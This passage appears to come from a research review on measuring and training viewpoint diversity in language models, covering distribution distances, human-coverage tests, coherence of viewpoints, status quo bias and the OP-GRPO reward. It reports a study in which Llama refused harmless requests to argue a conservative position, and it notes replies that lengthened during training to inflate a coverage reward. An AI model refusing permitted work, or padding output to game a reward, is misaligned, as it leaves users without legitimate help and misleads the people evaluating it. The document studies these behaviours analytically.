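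The researchers also gave the models nine mathematical problems, ten times each, and had GPT-5 sort the proofs by strategy. The models repeatedly used Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but they differed on other problems. For Fermat's little theorem, another result about primes, the two Gemini models used induction, while the two GPT models preferred a proof using Euler's theorem, so the proof a student sees may depend on which chatbot she uses.

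Here, errors could still be counted as diversity. GPT-5 was instructed to judge only a proof's approach, not its correctness, so a flawed proof by an unusual route would have counted as a new strategy. This doesn't undermine the finding that models were narrow, since any such proofs would have made them look less narrow. But it would be a problem for someone using the same method to show that a new model was more diverse.

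Kirsten and colleagues tried three temperature settings with Gemini 3 Flash, and the number of people it named hardly changed. Two sample stories about a chemist, written at different temperatures, have openings that share little wording, but both are about Antoine Lavoisier. A measure based on wording would have recorded a large difference between them.

### What asking for alternatives recovers

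To estimate latent diversity, Kirsten and colleagues started a new conversation each time and gave the model a list of people it must not name. They also tried staying in one conversation and repeatedly asking, as a user might, "Can you suggest a different person?" Over ten replies, the exclusion lists produced an average of 7.8 valid names and the follow-up question 8.2, compared with 2.9 for ordinary repetition. Both methods worked better than repetition for all ten models, as did asking for ten responses at once.

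The two methods differed more when the researchers pooled the names from all the models. The follow-up question produced 511 different people, the exclusion lists 275, and ordinary repetition 227. The exclusion lists had pushed different models towards the same next-most-famous people. A method that makes each model's answers more varied may therefore add little to the variety that a population sees.

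When probing went on for 100 rounds, the model added no new name in 22% of them, usually because it repeated someone on the exclusion list. The rate was 5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 42% for Qwen 3. Models also invented people or put real ones in the wrong profession. 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid, including Aristotle, whom it listed as a woman philosopher.

Gemini 3 Flash shows why it is useful to distinguish accessible from latent diversity. Its ordinary replies were the narrowest of the ten models, but it produced an average of 88 valid names over 100 rounds of probing, more than any other model. Someone who saw only its ordinary replies might think it could name very few chemists.

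The ratio of accessible to latent diversity is less reliable. Qwen 2.5 often had a high ratio because it did badly under probing. Probing also doesn't always give an upper limit on diversity. When asked for stories about a poet, GPT-4o named 21 valid poets in 100 ordinary replies but only one valid poet across 100 rounds of probing. Researchers should report both diversity figures, since the ratio alone can't distinguish a model that gives most of its range in ordinary replies from one that responds badly to the probe.

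Neither of these domains involves contested questions, because their valid answers don't compete. By contrast, residents who want more car-free streets and residents who want to keep current access can't both get their way. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 500 short questions from ChatGPT users, and it labeled about 75% of them as having more than one valid answer, but that includes ordinary requests for suggestions. To test a model on a contested question in the same way, researchers would need a reference list of defensible positions, which is much harder to draw up than a list of chemists.

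### Matching the shares of human answers

Distributional pluralism requires the right proportions as well as the right answers. Suppose that in another city 70% of residents want broad expansion of car-free streets, 20% want exemptions and 10% want to keep current access. Let *P*(*y*) be the share of residents who give answer *y*, and *Q*(*y*) the share of a model's replies that do. The total variation distance between them is

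TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the model and the residents have no answer in common.

Researchers can also compare distributions with the KL divergence, the quantity in the KL penalty, but KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some residents do. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with *M*, the average of the two:

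JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when calculated with natural logarithms. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Sorensen and colleagues used. The table compares two hypothetical models with the residents. The first model follows an example from Wu and Bodhwani.

| | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access | TV | JS |
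|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

Both models have a total variation distance of only 0.1 from the residents, but Model A never expresses the view held by one resident in ten. Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to this omission. It is four times as high for Model A as for Model B, though Model A's 0.040 is still low on a scale that goes up to 0.69. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers, since a single distance can't show which opinions a model leaves out.

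The choice of formula can change the verdict on a model. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, a 2026 study of security surveys, asked models to produce the spread of answers that human experts would give. The models appeared to match the experts closely on a score based on Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, but most did much worse on a score of 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square statistic. Part of such a gap can come from scale alone. For Model A, 1 − JS is 0.96. The second score is 0.87 if χ² is calculated from the shares in the table, but 0.06 if it is calculated from the counts for 100 residents.

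Researchers can obtain the model's shares by sampling replies and sorting them, or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a list of answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found a problem with the second method. Before fine-tuning, the model gave almost no probability to any of the listed answers. With every *Q*(*y*) near zero, the total variation formula gives about 0.5, which makes the model look half right. When the researchers instead grouped generated answers by meaning, the distance was 1 for about 30% of the questions, because none of the model's answers matched any in the reference distribution.

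### Chance and hidden groups

Small samples make accurate models look less accurate than they are. If a researcher samples ten replies from a model whose true probabilities match the residents' exactly, the total variation distance between the replies and the residents' views will average about 0.14, which is larger than Model A's true distance. In 35% of such tests, the view held by a tenth of residents won't appear. With 100 replies, the average distance drops to about 0.05 and that view is almost certain to appear.

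Wu and Bodhwani point out that the human shares are uncertain too. If a survey reaches only 20 residents of one neighborhood, a 10% share is two people, and the share would be 15% if one more of the 20 held that view. A difference between two models may be smaller than this uncertainty.

A model can also come close to the human shares without any information about what people think. The even spread did so in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study. An even spread has the highest possible entropy, so it would look like the most pluralistic result if entropy were the only measure.

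Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a model that swaps two groups' preferences. The total variation distance is zero overall but 0.6 for each group. Researchers can detect the swap by calculating the distance for every group they have enough data on. Even then, a model could match each group's shares of answers on every question while combining answers that no real person would hold together.

### How much of the human range models reach

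Many human responses don't fall into a few countable options, so *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (August 2026) compares free-form responses without first sorting them into categories. The researchers turned human and model responses into embeddings and set a radius based on the typical distance between neighboring human responses. A model covers a human response if at least one of its outputs lies within that radius. They also measured how many of the model's outputs lie within the radius of at least one human response, a rough equivalent of validity.

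People don't cover one another's responses perfectly either, so the researchers held back a second human sample of the same size and measured how well it covered the first. The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, list ten unrelated words and write a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The five open-weight models were Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

| Coverage of human responses | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human sample |
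|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 21% | 50% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 22% | 55% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 40% | 53% | 89% |

Every model had lower coverage than the human sample on every task, and larger models had no consistent advantage. The models were worst at covering unusual responses, which lie far from most of the others. Pooling the outputs of several models helped less with each model added, and the pool still covered fewer human responses than a single human sample did.

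The size of the gap between the models and the human sample depends on the radius. For the rope task, the models' coverage averaged 40% of the human sample's with the main radius, 21% with a smaller one and 60% with a larger one. But the models covered less than the human sample at every radius, so that finding is fairly secure.

A higher temperature increased coverage but also produced more outputs outside the human range. For the rope task, the share inside fell from 97% to 92%. Only 90% of the second human sample fell inside the range, which casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that outputs outside it are arguably less useful. On all three tasks, people's responses fell outside the range more often than the models' did, even at the higher temperature. An unusual output may be noise or the kind of response that the models otherwise miss, and distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

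The fan fiction result should be interpreted with particular caution because the models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words on request, while the human texts were excerpts from stories fans had written for other fans. The models tended not to produce passages with sentence fragments or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. A writer asked simply for "a Harry Potter fanfiction story" has little reason to include either.

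This measure is close to the opposite of total variation. A single output is enough to cover a human response, so a model could get a full score while giving the minority's answer once in a thousand replies. Model A, which never gives that answer, would still fall short. The researchers propose extending their approach to free-text survey answers, which would bring it closer to contested questions. They would first need to check that the embeddings separate support for car-free streets from opposition to them. In an audit of 600 pairs, people and LLM judges found that when a model's story was close enough to cover a human one, the two clearly shared an event only 32% of the time.

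## Testing whether each viewpoint is coherent

The measures of spread described so far apply to answers to one question at a time. A viewpoint connects answers to different questions, so a model can produce the right spread of answers on every question without expressing any viewpoint that a real person holds.

### Right answers in the wrong combinations

Suppose a survey asks residents whether the city should close more streets to cars (A) or not (B), and whether the next street budget should go to wider sidewalks (A) or more parking (B). Half the residents answer A to both questions and half answer B to both. A model answers each question independently, choosing A half the time.

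| Pair of answers | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 50% | 25% |
| A, B | 0% | 25% |
| B, A | 0% | 25% |
| B, B | 50% | 25% |

The model matches both 50–50 splits exactly, yet half of its simulated residents hold a combination of answers that nobody in the city holds. The total variation distance between the model and the residents is zero on each question but 0.5 on the pairs of answers. The model's pairs even score higher on diversity, with a Hill-Shannon diversity of 4 compared with 2 for the residents' pairs. If ten questions divided residents in the same way, only one in 512 of the model's simulated residents would match a real one on all ten answers.

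Researchers can also cause this problem by how they collect answers. If they ask each question in a fresh session, nothing connects one answer to the next, so even a model that is consistent within a conversation will produce the mixed-up pairs. They need to ask both questions in one conversation or give the model the same description of a resident each time.

Real people's views are less consistent than those of the residents in this example. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, cite research showing that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. They had 43 models answer survey questions as American voters, vote on bills as legislators and decide cases as Supreme Court justices. Models that looked moderate overall often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others,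 much as moderate voters do.

A resident can support both gun rights and car-free streets and have good reasons for each, so agreement with a party line is the wrong standard for coherence. Comparing pairs of answers with survey data shows which combinations are rare, but a rare combination may still be coherent, so researchers have to test the viewpoint itself.

### What a viewpoint should withstand

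Take the view that the city should expand car-free streets with exemptions, because some residents cannot walk far. A model that can really present this view should pass four tests:

1. It gives the same verdict when someone rewords the question.
2. Its verdicts on related questions are compatible. It should also favor benches and curb ramps on the closed streets, for example.
3. Its reasons support its verdict. If the user adds that a free shuttle now takes these residents from door to door, the case for exemptions should weaken.
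4. The view stays the same when the user asks for detail. A draft of the actual rules should still let these residents through.

A model can pass the rewording test by answering "it depends" every time, and a high coverage score is not evidence about any of the four. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) therefore treat instability, position and coverage as separate dimensions. They represent each reply as a point in a space and measure instability as the distance between replies to equivalent prompts. This works only if small changes in a text produce small changes in its position. They exclude arithmetic and computer code because changing one character there can completely change the meaning, but adding "not" to a sentence about car-free streets has much the same effect.

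### Consistency on questions of value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran an early large test in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, using models that are now superseded, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The test had about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics, and GPT-4 wrote most of them. The researchers compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages.

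Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency with a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score is zero if a model gives each answer with the same probability every time, and about 0.46 if it switches completely between two answers. On related questions about American topics, 84 human participants averaged 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot and 0.12 for its base model. The chatbot was much less consistent on euthanasia, where it scored about 0.4, than on women's rights, where it scored zero. Moore and colleagues concluded that large models were at least as consistent as people.

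That comparison favors the models. Each person gave a single answer, so any change counted as a complete switch, whereas a model could shift only some of its probability and get a low score. A model that answered every question 50–50 would get a perfect score of zero without expressing any view. This may partly explain why the base models did well, since they tend to spread their probability more widely.

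The score for related questions also can't distinguish a contradiction from a subtle position. A person may think euthanasia is wrong and still think the law should allow it. Moore and colleagues mention this possibility, and they expected less consistency across related questions than across paraphrases. Someone has to read the reasons given for the answers to tell whether they contradict each other or reflect a subtle position.

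### Assigned viewpoints and unfamiliar cases

Later researchers have looked at whether a model can hold an assigned viewpoint. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, proposes a property called ideological depth, which combines how reliably a model adopts a political persona with how many distinct political features it has internally. Kabir counted the features using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which researchers can label.

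Kabir compared two 2024 models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 126 political prompts. Gemma answered readily as either a liberal or a conservative, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Switching off a small set of Gemma's political features made it refuse more often. Kabir concludes that a model may refuse to argue a harmless position because it lacks the ability, rather than because a safety rule forbids it.

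This is an interesting explanation for failures of steerable pluralism, but the evidence comes from only two small models. The feature counts also depend on the tools used to count them, and the tool for Llama was built for its base model rather than the chatbot. Having many political features doesn't show that a model can combine them into a sound argument. Gemma, like Llama, gave less consistent answers as a conservative than as a liberal.

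Models' default political leanings seem fairly stable as a conversation develops. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, each with several stages. No model's average position moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the fourth. The averages could hide larger changes, though, because a model that moved left in half the scenarios and right in the other half would appear not to have moved.

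Models have been less consistent when assigned roles. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate real social media users whose political leanings were known. Most simulated users posted replies from across the political spectrum, whatever leaning the researchers had specified. Simulations of users classed as neutral were often partisan. The measure of consistency compares only political leanings, so even a simulated user that passed might have given reasons the real one would reject.

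*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) comes closer to testing reasons. The researchers told models to emphasize a moral value and then measured their political positions. Emphasizing care or fairness moved the models towards the libertarian left, and emphasizing authority or purity moved them towards the authoritarian right, which broadly matches what psychologists have found in people. But the size and coherence of the shifts varied with the value and the wording of the prompt. Even a reliable shift might reflect only which words tend to appear together in political writing.

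An unfamiliar case makes that kind of imitation harder. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy invented a society of sentient geometric shapes and asked seven models to apply Rawls's theory of justice and that of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick to it. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. A similar test of views about car-free streets could use an invented city with canals instead of roads, where a model could not rely on familiar slogans about cars.

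### Movement and fidelity

When a user asks for the viewpoint of a real group, researchers can compare the result with what members of that group think. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether steering brings the model closer to them:

improvement = *D*(unsteered, target) − *D*(steered, target)

Here *D* is a distance between two distributions of answers, such as total variation, and the target is the group's actual distribution. The result is positive if the instruction moved the model's answers closer to the group's, and negative if it moved them further away.

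Suppose that among residents with limited mobility, 20% want broad expansion of car-free streets, 70% want exemptions and 10% want to keep current access. Without steering, a model gives these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the total variation distance between its answers and the group's is 0.4. The table shows three ways the model might respond when instructed to answer as a member of this group.

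| Expansion / exemptions / current access | Movement from unsteered answers | Remaining distance from the group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0% / 20% / 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

A test that measured only how much the answers changed would rank the first response last, though it is by far the most faithful. The response that always asks for exemptions stereotypes the group by attributing its most common opinion to every member, but it still gets a positive score because the unsteered model was even further off. A model that already matches the group can't improve at all. Researchers should therefore report the remaining distance from the group's answers as well as the improvement.

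Stereotypes are likely because a label such as "Republican" or "wheelchair user" gives very little information about what people in the group believe. The model has to fill in the rest from associations in its training text, which may exaggerate how distinctive the group is. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the group hardly differs from other people. The label should barely change the model's answers to those questions, so a large change suggests that the model is relying on stereotypes. They also recommend rewording the label to check that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

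Models can misrepresent people's views even when given fuller descriptions of them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models the profiles of 978 survey respondents. The models' answers were less diverse than the respondents', and the models misrepresented groups defined by a combination of traits. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), richer persona descriptions let larger models reach more extreme economic positions but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

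Larger models generally respond more to political labels. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested moved in the intended direction when given a right-wing authoritarian persona. With a left-wing libertarian persona, all the models with at least 70 billion parameters moved as intended, but some smaller ones gave mixed answers on economic questions. The study measured movement on a political test and didn't compare the answers with those of any human group, so it doesn't show that larger models represent anyone more accurately.

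Some viewpoints have no matching population. If the resident asks the model to put clean air first, no survey can provide the correct split of answers, so researchers have to check whether the model's verdict follows from that value. Naming a value may not be enough to make a model answer according to it. Moore and colleagues added the names of basic human values, such as universalism, to questions designed to measure those values. Naming an unrelated value typically changed the answers more than naming the relevant one.

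### Existing policies and new ones

A model can change its verdict even when nobody has asked for a different viewpoint. In October 2026, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* reported that chatbots agreed with plans 70% of the time when the plans were already in place, but only 34% when they were new. The underlying paper is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, in *Environmental Research Communications*.

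ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the policy experiment in more detail. In one prompt, a political staffer asked a chatbot about a proposal to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

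The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this one and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which gave 28,800 responses from six chatbots. Another model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between chatbots. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

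The gap between 70% and 34% means that in at least 36% of the matched pairs, the chatbots endorsed the policy when it was presented as existing but not when it was presented as new. ScholarPeer reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times as high for existing policies. The two averages imply an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. The study found no strong sign of the same bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

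People have a similar bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample evaluated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants rated the identical layout lower when it was described as planned than when it was described as already in place. This change in wording affected ratings more than whether the participant was a cyclist or a regular driver. A distributionally pluralistic model should presumably reproduce some of this bias, but there is no reason for a model advising a city council to do so.

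### One unstable view or several stable ones

A preference for existing policies can be coherent. Repealing a rule disrupts plans people have made around it, and a rule that has survived for years may have merits that a short prompt doesn't mention. Someone who gives weight to these considerations can reasonably oppose introducing a rule and also oppose repealing it once it is in place.

If the chatbots' answers reflect such a view, their reasons should mention the drawbacks of switching, and the gap should shrink when the prompt says that switching itself has none. Those drawbacks would tip the decision when the two options are nearly equal but not when one is far better, whereas a simple habit of endorsing whatever exists would affect the answers however much the options differ.

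Other changes of wording give no reason for a different answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' advice on moral dilemmas depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant taking the action. People didn't show this bias. No sensible view about a dilemma depends on which word expresses it, so the models' bias is good evidence of incoherence.

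Political wording is harder to interpret because it often indicates what the user thinks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with questions that used either side's preferred terms or built in either side's assumptions. Switching from one side's terms to the other's shifted the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and switching assumptions shifted it by 1.14 points. A model might have several coherent viewpoints and choose between them by the user's vocabulary. A resident who asks about the "war on cars" and a neighbor who asks about "safe streets" would then each get a well-argued answer without learning that the other exists.

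Aldahoul and colleagues likewise describe a model as having a family of response distributions, which vary with its role and instructions, instead of a single ideology. That description fits both a model with several coherent viewpoints and an erratic one. To tell them apart, researchers could vary a question's framing with and without a viewpoint named in the prompt. If the answer changes only when no viewpoint is named, the framing was probably selecting the viewpoint. If the answer still changes when one is named, and nothing in that viewpoint justifies the change, the viewpoint itself is unstable.

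Researchers could also check by asking related questions later in the same conversation. If the "safe streets" wording brings out a real viewpoint, the model should go on to favor sidewalks over parking, and the "war on cars" wording should lead to the opposite. The pairs of answers would then cluster like the residents' A, A and B, B. If the framing affects only the first answer, the later answers won't depend on it. Researchers would also have to repeat each wording many times, since some answers will change by chance, and keep the follow-up questions neutral, so that the answers aren't consistent merely because the user kept using the same vocabulary.

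## Training a model to put several viewpoints in one response

A model has to present several viewpoints before anyone can test whether each one is coherent. The easiest method is to ask for them in the prompt. Developers can also have several models contribute to one reply, or train a single model to include several viewpoints by default.

### Asking for several perspectives

Sorensen and colleagues suggested that developers could approximate the Overton window by sampling a model several times, perhaps with a prompt that asks for diverse outputs. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, tested such prompts on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Their prompt asks for opinions from different people, each with a stance, a few words naming the criteria behind it, and a reason. For the statement "It's good to be a hard worker",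 GPT-4 produced some opinions that agreed, based on productivity, and others that disagreed, based on burnout.

Asking for criteria helped weak models such as GPT-3 the most. GPT-4 barely gained, and without an example in the prompt, asking for criteria made its opinions less varied. One example of a full answer worked better than five, apparently because models given more examples stuck to them more closely.

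Hayati and colleagues also kept asking GPT-4 for further opinions, up to 20 per statement, and had it group those with similar criteria. For social norms, the median was 8 groups of criteria for agreeing and 7 for disagreeing. When people wrote opinions on the same kinds of statements, their criteria formed 9 to 11 groups per side, compared with about 8 for GPT-4. One person usually produced less variety than the model, but two or more people together produced more. Models of that generation could already list a fairly wide range of reasons when asked in the right way.

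Most users don't ask that way, and vaguer requests work less well. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) added instructions such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." The gains were unstable, and the replies often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. Other researchers have tried to automate the search for a good prompt. In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, PICACO, which keeps revising a prompt to tie the response more closely to a set of target values, but they criticize its evaluation for covering few values and relying on scores from a possibly biased language model.

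### Merging comments from community models

Feng and colleagues' own method gets the viewpoints from separate models. They took six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained each on a different body of text: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning American material, from either news outlets or Reddit. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment. A larger main model then reads the question and all six comments and writes one reply. The method works even when the developer can't retrain the main model, because the main model only has to read the comments.

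Feng and colleagues measured how many of the values relevant to a situation each reply expressed. Their method beat the best alternative by 27.8% when the main model was the chat version of Llama 2 13B and by 50.3% when it was ChatGPT. Human annotators also judged the method's replies more pluralistic than those from prompting alone.

On average, though, only 51.2% of the community models' comments appeared in at least one sentence of the final reply. The share was higher for the Reddit models (57.7%) than for the news models (44.7%). About a third of the sentences in the replies contained material that no community model had supplied. The main model therefore has a good deal of control over what the reply includes, and it can omit a viewpoint that has its own community model.

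A community without its own model depends entirely on what the main model adds. Feng and colleagues' six sources were mostly American, and this affected the results when they used the system for distributional pluralism and compared its answers with national surveys. The improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, adding the extra models reduced the distance from American answers from 0.283 to 0.217 but increased the distance from Nigerian answers from 0.274 to 0.296, leaving Nigerians slightly worse represented.

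Adding a model for a missing community helps the system represent that community's views. Feng and colleagues trained further models on descriptions of cultural norms, one per continent. Adding the Asian or the African model reduced the distance from survey answers in the relevant countries by 5.2% and 6.7% respectively. In the Overton test with ChatGPT, a pool that combined the political and cultural models expressed 38% of the relevant values, compared with 29% for the political models alone. But somebody has to notice that a community is missing and find enough text by its members. Residents who can't walk far may have strong views on car-free streets but no newspaper or forum of their own. The system also runs seven models for every reply, though the extra computation matters less if the main model is very large.

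### The reference perspectives behind OP-GRPO

Fu and colleagues train one small model to present several viewpoints in a reply, without help from other models or a special request from the user. Their method, OP-GRPO, rewards a reply for matching a list of reference perspectives, so the results depend heavily on where that list comes from.

The list comes from ValuePrism, a dataset introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). It is based on 31,000 situations that people had typed into a demonstration of an AI system for moral judgments. For each situation, GPT-4 wrote an average of about seven relevant values, rights and duties, briefly explained each one, and labeled whether it supported or opposed the action. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favor.

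People checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three annotators approved 91% of the entries. They suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. This is decent evidence that the entries are sensible but weaker evidence that they are complete, since approving a list is much easier than thinking of what it lacks. Another 613 annotators from varied backgrounds also judged the entries, with no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States. *Value Kaleidoscope* warns that the data may favor the values of majority groups.

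Fu and colleagues rewrote each entry as a sentence of the form "In the perspective of [name], [explanation]". They found that more than half of the situations had at least one redundant perspective, often because a value and a duty expressed the same idea. They removed the duplicates with the help of Qwen3 14B, a mid-sized open model. Where only three or four perspectives remained, the same model wrote new ones to bring the total to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them. Fu and colleagues call the final set "human reference perspectives", although language models wrote nearly all of it.

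### Why one-to-one matching matters

To reward coverage, the training software has to identify which reference perspectives a reply contains. Fu and colleagues use a small embedding model that scores how similar two sentences are. They trained it on about 15,000 sets of three sentences to score a perspective as more similar to a rewording of itself than to a different perspective on the same situation.

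The simplest procedure matches each generated perspective to its most similar reference and counts the match if the similarity score is high enough. This can count one idea twice. If a reply about car-free streets has one line about cleaner air and another about less exhaust, both match the clean-air reference. Shared wording makes the problem worse, because any two sentences that mention car-free streets get a higher similarity score than their arguments warrant.

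Fu and colleagues first mask words that come from the question. They then find the pair of one generated and one reference perspective with the highest similarity score. If the score is at least 0.70, they accept the pair, remove both sentences, and repeat the search with the rest. Once the cleaner-air sentence is matched to the clean-air reference, the exhaust sentence has to match a different reference or go unmatched.

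In a test on paraphrased perspectives, this procedure got every match right in 94.4% of cases, compared with about 82% for the best language model tested as a matcher. One-to-one matching during training also raised the final model's score on situations with five references from 39.4 to 54.6, on a coverage measure explained below. Embeddings are known to have trouble separating a claim from its negation, and the paraphrase test gives little evidence about whether this similarity model can do so.

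### A worked reward

The reward for a reply is the sum of three parts:

*R* = coverage reward + uniqueness reward + format reward

The coverage reward rises in steps: 0.3 for any coverage above zero, 0.6 from 20%, 0.9 from 40%, 1.2 from 60% and 1.5 from 80%. Uniqueness is the share of the reply's own perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates. It earns 0.3 if all of them are distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, and 0.1 if more than 60% are. The format reward is up to 0.2 for following the required layout. Near-duplicate lines reduce it by 0.2, but not below zero.

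The table applies these rules to four invented replies about car-free streets. The five invented references are clean air, child safety, access for people who can't walk far, trade for local shops, and the freedom to drive.

| Invented reply | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, access, trade, freedom | 4/5: 1.5 | 4/4: 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.64 |
| Air, exhaust, access, trade | 3/5: 1.2 | 3/4: 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 | −0.45 |
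| Air, access | 2/5: 0.9 | 2/2: 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.15 |
| Air | 1/5: 0.6 | 1/1: 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −1.04 |

The second reply covers more than the third but scores lower because it repeats itself. With the simpler matching, its two lines about air would have counted as separate matches, raising its coverage to 4/5 and its total to 1.6, which would have put it in second place.

The last column shows how group relative policy optimization, the GRPO in the method's name, uses these totals. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 1.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.34. Training makes the tokens in replies with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in other replies less likely. It also limits the size of each change and applies a KL penalty.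 Because each reply is compared only with others in its group, a total of 1.4 gets a slightly negative advantage here but would get a positive one in a weaker group.

OP-GRPO uses the same pressure that causes collapse in ordinary preference training, but gives the highest score to a reply that contains many perspectives. If the training succeeds, every resident gets much the same overview.

The coverage reward rises in steps, and a reply that covers four of five references already gets the full 1.5. If four references favor closing streets and one opposes it, a reply can therefore leave out the only objection without losing any reward. The reward also has no term for validity, so a perspective that matches no reference isn't penalized as long as it differs from the others.

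Replies kept getting longer during training without the uniqueness reward, but their length stabilized with it. Fu and colleagues interpret the growth as a way of increasing coverage through length alone. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the score on five-reference situations from 54.6 to 43.7.

### What the trained models scored

Before the reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 16,000 sample replies by Qwen3 14B. Each reply has a list of one-sentence perspectives, which the reward uses, followed by a readable summary for the user.

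The main evaluation uses situations from the same dataset that were held out of training. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, estimates the probability that the reply expresses each reference perspective. The score is the average probability times 100, so a score of 46.7 doesn't mean that the reply covered 46.7% of the perspectives. The table also shows GPT-5.4's ratings of general quality, from 1 to 5, and results on an adjusted version of OvertonBench in which Gemini 2.5 Flash predicts participants' ratings.

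| Model | Entailment score | Adjusted OvertonBench | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary prompt | 16.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for perspectives | 27.2 | 0.326 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B, after OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 | 4.73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, asked for perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 | 4.20 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 | 4.40 |
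| GPT-5.4, asked for perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 | 4.58 |

Fu and colleagues' headline result is that the 3B model scored 37.4% higher than GPT-OSS (46.7 versus 34.0), which has about seven times as many parameters. The 3B model's own improvement was even larger, from 16.6 to 46.7. The trained models also did better than prompted ones when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese.

On the adjusted OvertonBench, the ranking reversed, with GPT-OSS scoring 0.421 and the trained Qwen2.5 3B scoring 0.359, a small gain over the 0.326 it got from prompting. Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.424 after training, but it had scored 0.394 when simply asked for perspectives. Training still improved both small models on new questions, but they lost much of their advantage over larger models.

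Even these scores depend on a change to the benchmark. Fu and colleagues told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, and not to penalize a response for including others. This is a defensible way to correct the original benchmark's tendency to favor one-sided replies, but it also suits a model trained to list perspectives. Because of the change, these scores aren't comparable with those that Poole-Dayan and colleagues obtained from human ratings.

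GPT-5.4 rated the replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, much as Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 do in 2024. The ratings show that the training didn't make the replies worse in these respects. They aren't evidence of pluralism, because a well-written one-sided essay could get full marks.

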